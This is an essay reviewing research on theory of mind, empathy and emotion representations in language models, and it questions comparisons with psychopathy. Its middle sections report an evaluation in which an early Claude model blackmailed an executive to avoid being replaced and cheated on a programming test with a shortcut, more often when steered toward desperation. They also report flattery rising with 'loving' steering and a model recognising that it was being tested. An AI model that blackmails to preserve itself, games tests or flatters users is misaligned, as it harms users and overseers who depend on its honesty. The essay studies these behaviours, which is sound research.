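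*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) investigated where the reasoning goes wrong. GPT-4 answered only about 20 per cent of the transparent-container stories correctly, and adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. When the story said that the woman looked at the container and recognised its contents, GPT-4 got about 90 per cent right. It could evidently work out what she would believe once it was told what she had seen, but it missed that people can see through transparent things. This is common sense, though working out what someone can see is also part of perspective-taking.

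In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that newer models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude, coped better with altered stories and changes of wording. Ullman's stories had been public for years and could have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. They think these models find the right answer more reliably, but doubt that the models reason about minds in a new way.

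### Acting on what someone believes

The friend at dinner had to work out that the woman had lost her job and also do something about it. *DialToM* (2026) describes a similar distinction by Riemer and colleagues. "Literal" theory of mind is predicting what another agent will do, and "functional" theory of mind is adapting one's own behaviour sensibly to that agent.

Models can be much better at answering questions about what others believe than at acting on those beliefs. *EnactToM* (2026) gave seven leading models tasks that required coordinating with others, and also asked them what the others believed. On the hardest tasks, the models answered 45 per cent of the belief questions correctly on average, but none completed a single task reliably across repeated attempts. In single attempts, Gemini-Pro got 63 per cent on beliefs and succeeded at 7 per cent of the tasks. Long tasks can fail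 for many reasons, such as bad planning, so the low success rate doesn't measure perspective-taking alone. But the results do show that a good score on belief questions is a poor guide to how a model will treat the people who hold those beliefs.

In simpler settings some models act on their predictions quite well. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the player would react to its choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model earned much less, but all three improved a great deal when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice first, and GPT-4.1 then matched people too.

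This looks like the difference between ability and propensity, since the models did better at something when told to do it. But the instruction raised Gemini's earnings even though its predictions were worse than chance. The instruction must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model switch between working and shirking more often.

GPT-5 also did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors when playing opponents of varying sophistication. The comparison was uneven, because people had three seconds to choose and GPT-5 could reason before each move. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that models only recognise stories they have seen before.

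### The user's emotions inside the model

A model might produce a fitting reply by reacting to words such as "funeral", without representing what the user feels. Researchers can investigate this more directly in models than in people, because they can record all of a model's internal activity while it reads.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did so with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They gave it 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and recorded its activity at 29 successive levels of processing. At each level they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the emotion in the description from the model's activity. On descriptions held back from training, the best probe was right 63.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a classifier that used only the words in each description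 got 54.6 per cent.

The model's activity therefore contained some information about emotion beyond the choice of words, but not much. The probe was no better than the word-based classifier at telling "afraid" from "terrified".

Bollepally and colleagues next had the model write 200 replies. The model gave 1.89 times as much attention (the weight it places on earlier text) to parts of the user's message related to the emotion as to other parts. But neither the attention result nor the probes show that those parts shaped the reply. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an accurate probe shows that information is present, but doesn't show that changing it would change what the model writes.

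The researchers measured how closely the internal pattern for each message and each reply matched the pattern for the user's emotion, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average fell from 0.239 for messages to 0.125 for replies. It fell most for fury and rose slightly for gratitude.

Bollepally and colleagues call an appropriate response "affective empathy". In the terms used here it is neither emotion sharing nor concern, because a call-centre worker can respond appropriately by reading from a script. The falling match isn't evidence of coldness, because a calm reply is often the kindest response to someone who is furious, as the researchers recognise. Some of the emotion labels are also hard to infer from the messages. In one message labelled "furious", the user says only that they spent five hours baking a cake.

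### Asking a model about its feelings

The claim that models understand feelings without sharing them rests partly on a questionnaire. Williams and Rosman gave their 11 models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks respondents how often statements about their reactions to other people are true. GPT-4o scored 14, the highest of any model, while psychology students had averaged about 45. Williams and Rosman took the models' low scores as a sign of low affective empathy, though the questionnaire doesn't separate sharing other people's feelings from being concerned for them.

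A woman who says she is often upset by others' misfortunes may be flattering herself, but she has some experience to go on. A model's answer is text that its training made likely. A model trained to deny having feelings and one trained to sound warm would get very different scores, even if they reacted to users in the same way. The score measures how a model has learned to describe itself, so even a score of 60 would not have shown that GPT-4o felt for people.

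The scores may also have been calculated incorrectly. Five of the 11 models scored exactly 0. Half of the questionnaire's 16 statements describe a lack of empathy, and the standard method reverses the scores for those. Someone who answers "never" to everything therefore gets 32 out of 64, and a score of 0 requires the least empathetic answer to every statement. Williams and Rosman describe their scores as the sum of the answers. If they didn't reverse any, the zeros may come from models that answered "never" throughout, perhaps because they were denying all feelings, and part of the gap between models and people is a scoring error.

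Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a poor measure of affective empathy, but they still attribute the models' low scores to a lack of genuine emotional experience. They may be right, though the questionnaire provides no independent evidence for that explanation.

### Emotion patterns that change behaviour

A better method is to alter something inside the model and see what happens. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. To find the pattern for an emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", they averaged the model's activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They could then strengthen or weaken the pattern while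 the model did something else, which is called steering.

In one test, the model played an AI assistant at a company. It learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, it had to write a program to add up lists of numbers faster than any legitimate method allowed. It could cheat by using a shortcut that worked for the lists in the test but would give wrong answers for others.

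| Change to the model | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the finished version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone. Steering also changed the model's stated preferences about what to do. Other researchers have used similar methods to change the emotional tone of models' writing, as in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025). *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects even in models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

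Emotion patterns thus influence what a model does. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions", meaning that they make the model behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern in the programming task, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. This is another reason not to rely on a model's own description of its state.

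None of this settles whether the model feels anything. A novelist who decides that a character is desperate will make the character act that way, even if the novelist is content. Sofroniew and colleagues think that models learn these patterns in much the same way, by predicting what people in stories and conversations will do next. They add that the patterns still matter, because the assistant that users talk to is itself a character the model plays. That is a good argument about behaviour, but it doesn't address whether the model has feelings.

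The patterns differ from human emotions. A model has no heart rate or hormones, and according to some theories, emotions are basically states of the body. A person who has had terrible news stays sad when reading a cheerful sentence, while the patterns mostly follow whatever is relevant to the next few words. But lasting moods may be the wrong thing to look for, because a model can draw on any earlier part of a conversation.

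### Whether models share a user's emotions

Emotion sharing requires a model to have not just an emotion pattern but a state of its own that arises because the user is in a similar state. The evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly suggests that it lacks such a state.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the patterns at the end of a user's message with those just before the model's reply. The two sets barely correlated across eight messages (*r* = 0.11). The "loving" pattern became stronger before every reply, whether the user was frightened, rude or bored. However, the researchers had chosen messages that called for a reply with a different emotion, so the correlation doesn't show how often the model mirrors people in general.

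A more revealing example is a message in which a user cheerfully says that some Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" pattern was stronger when the dose was dangerously high than when it was safe. A listener who only caught the user's mood would feel cheerful in both cases. The model's activity followed the danger to the user, which is closer to what a concerned friend would notice.

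It is also unclear whether any of these emotions belong to the model. Neuroscientists who study emotional sharing in people look for overlap between the responses to one's own pain and to someone else's. Overlap is easy to find in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the same patterns represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. The model does represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, but it does this in the same way for any two speakers. Sofroniew and colleagues found no pattern reserved for the assistant, though they may have missed one. Unless the model has an emotional state that is distinctly its own, overlap can't show that it has come to share a user's.

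### Caring words and protective conduct

Concern doesn't require sharing another person's feelings, so a model could in principle have something like concern without feeling sad when a user is sad. Caring words are very weak evidence of concern, because companies train models to produce them. A helpful act is better evidence, but a model may help because of a rule or because similar replies earned approval in training. A stable disposition to protect the user's interests, including when the user would prefer something else, would count as concern, at least in its effects on behaviour.

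Strengthening a pattern that makes a language model's words more loving can also make the model worse at looking after someone. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now scared to paint. The unaltered model suggested coincidence and selective memory, proposed a way to check, and advised talking to someone about the anxiety. When the "loving" pattern was strengthened, the model told the user that the paintings might reflect "extraordinary intuition" and called them a gift. When the pattern was weakened, the model rejected the belief more bluntly than the unaltered model had. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" generally made the model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and weakening them made it harsher.

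Further training can have the opposite effect. Sofroniew and colleagues tested the model before and after its training as an assistant, using a message from a user who said they had stopped seeing most people because only the AI really listened. The earlier version expressed some worry, but also said it was honoured and offered to help maintain their "special connection". The later version was less flattering and said directly that the isolation was a warning sign. A concerned friend might say the same, but one good answer doesn't establish a disposition.

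The blackmail results bear on how stable such a disposition is. The steered figures are weaker evidence than the unsteered one, since a drug can also make a kind person behave badly. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed an executive in a fictional office to avoid being replaced in 22 per cent of runs. But the executive was not a user who had asked it for help, and none of these studies measured how consistently a model protects users when doing so conflicts with their wishes or with the company's profits.

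### How people rate models' empathy

People often rate models' replies as highly empathic. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues collected patients' questions from a public forum and compared physicians' answers with ChatGPT's. Health professionals rated the chatbot's answers as better and more empathic. Williams and Rosman point out that doctors have many other demands on their time, so the result doesn't show that they care less.

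The ratings depend on who people think wrote the reply. In 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues had participants read AI-written replies and told some of them that a person had written the replies. Participants found the same kind of reply more empathic when they believed it came from a person, especially when it expressed shared feeling or care.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separately varied how much cognitive and affective empathy Gemini 2.0 showed. They instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal signs that it understood the user's state of mind (cognitive empathy) and that it shared the user's feelings (affective empathy). Fifty-seven people talked to it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the change in ratings between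 the minimal and maximal versions.

| Rating | More affective cues | More cognitive cues |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +0.49 | +0.37 |
| Closeness to the user | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| Trust | No significant change | +0.50 |
| Usefulness | No significant change | +0.87 |

Affective cues made the chatbot seem more human, closer and more similar to the user, but not more trustworthy or useful. Cognitive cues improved all of these ratings. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests a chatbot can't easily earn trust just by claiming to share someone's feelings.

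However, participants didn't separate the two kinds of empathy cleanly. The affective instructions raised their ratings of the chatbot's understanding by 0.46 points, more than the cognitive instructions did (0.31). The cognitive instructions had a larger effect on how competent it seemed (0.80), so people may have trusted that version because it gave better answers rather than because it seemed to understand them. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, and most were students of about 20. Most importantly, the ratings describe how a chatbot comes across. The same model seemed more or less caring under different instructions, without any change in what it was disposed to do for people.

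### The comparison with psychopathy

The best case for comparing language models to people with psychopathy starts from this gap between understanding feelings and being moved by them. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and colleagues argued that research on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising emotions and performing the right response, neglects feeling, and so risks producing sociopathic machines. Their reasoning resembles Blair's account of the boy whose sister's tears hold him back, because a machine that cannot be hurt lacks that restraint. They therefore proposed making artificial agents vulnerable, so that the agents could learn what harm is from their own experience.

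Skill at reading people does not by itself protect them. A language model that recognises a user's loneliness could use that knowledge to comfort them or to sell them a more expensive subscription, and warm words would make either easier.

Comparing language models to people with psychopathy relies on the popular picture of psychopathy. In the pooled studies, people with psychopathic traits are slightly worse than average at perspective-taking and have a modest deficit in affective empathy, if they have one at all. A model that beats most people at perspective-taking and feels nothing would fit that picture much better than most people with psychopathy do.

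Besides weak resonance with others, psychopathy involves self-interest, a strong pull towards rewards, little fear of punishment, and impulsiveness. Someone who cheats a friend, for instance, wants the money. The blackmailing model may look self-interested because it acted to avoid replacement, and cheating on a programming task may look like reward-seeking. But neither result shows that the model wants to survive or enjoys success. It could be continuing a story in which a threatened machine fights back, or repeating a tactic that training happened to reinforce.

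The model's emotional pattern also mostly doesn't match psychopathy. People with psychopathy have a reputation for coolness, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worst when the researchers made it more desperate or less calm. One finding does fit the comparison. When they weakened the "nervous" pattern, the model blackmailed more often and showed few moral reservations, rather like a person with little fear. The same misconduct can evidently come from something like panic or something like coldness, and the comparison with psychopathy draws attention only to the coldness.

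These results also raise a doubt about Christov-Moore and colleagues' remedy of making machines vulnerable. An agent that can be harmed has a reason to become desperate, and in this model desperation made harm to others more likely. The patterns came from human writing rather than real vulnerability, so an agent built to their design might behave differently. Still, vulnerability could give a machine a motive to protect itself before it has any sympathy for others.

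The deepest difference between people and language models is in what a test score means. People have similar bodies and brains and grow up in broadly similar ways, so psychologists know what usually produces a high score and can interpret a low one. If a man's skin doesn't respond to a crying face, he differs from other men who have the same sweat glands and have cried themselves. Models lack that shared biology, so the same answers on the same test may have quite different causes, and a low score doesn't mean that a model is missing something it would normally have.

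People with psychopathy have feelings of their own. The prisoners in Decety and colleagues' study responded typically when they imagined themselves in pain, so their difficulty was in extending that response to others. If a language model has no feelings at all, it has no such response to extend, and the word "callous" hardly applies to it.

The comparison with autism is also weak. Models that reason step by step are more reliable on altered stories, and some autistic people also describe using explicit reasoning to work out what others feel. But many autistic people are strongly affected by others' distress, and many have trouble with fast, ambiguous conversation, a difficulty with no obvious counterpart in a program that reads text.

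### Evidence that would change the picture

Useful evidence about perspective-taking would come from new situations in which a model has to act on what it infers. Models' high scores would reflect a general skill if they regularly took a person's false belief into account when deciding what to tell that person, on previously unpublished tasks, but something narrower if small changes to the situation still led to confident mistakes.

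Researchers looking for emotion sharing in a language model would need to show that a user's distress puts the model into a state that also arises when things go badly for the model itself, and that this state affects unrelated work. Suppose a model becomes more cautious in a programming task after reading an unrelated message from a grieving user. If suppressing the state removed the effect, and the state didn't appear when the model merely wrote about a grieving character, the state would serve some of the functions that shared feeling serves in people. It could do so without being felt, and there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine.

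Batson's experiments, in which some people could easily leave instead of helping, suggest a way to test a language model for concern. Researchers could give the model an easy way to earn a high rating while leaving the user worse off, for example by agreeing with a dangerous plan. A model that kept protecting users would have something that functions like concern. The evidence would be stronger if the model did this when it had no sign that anyone was checking and when the user resented it.

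A model would come closer to psychopathy if it repeatedly exploited people for its own gain across very different tasks and was hardly deterred by the threat of correction. Researchers would first have to establish that it had lasting aims of its own, which they cannot do from a single staged blackmail scenario.
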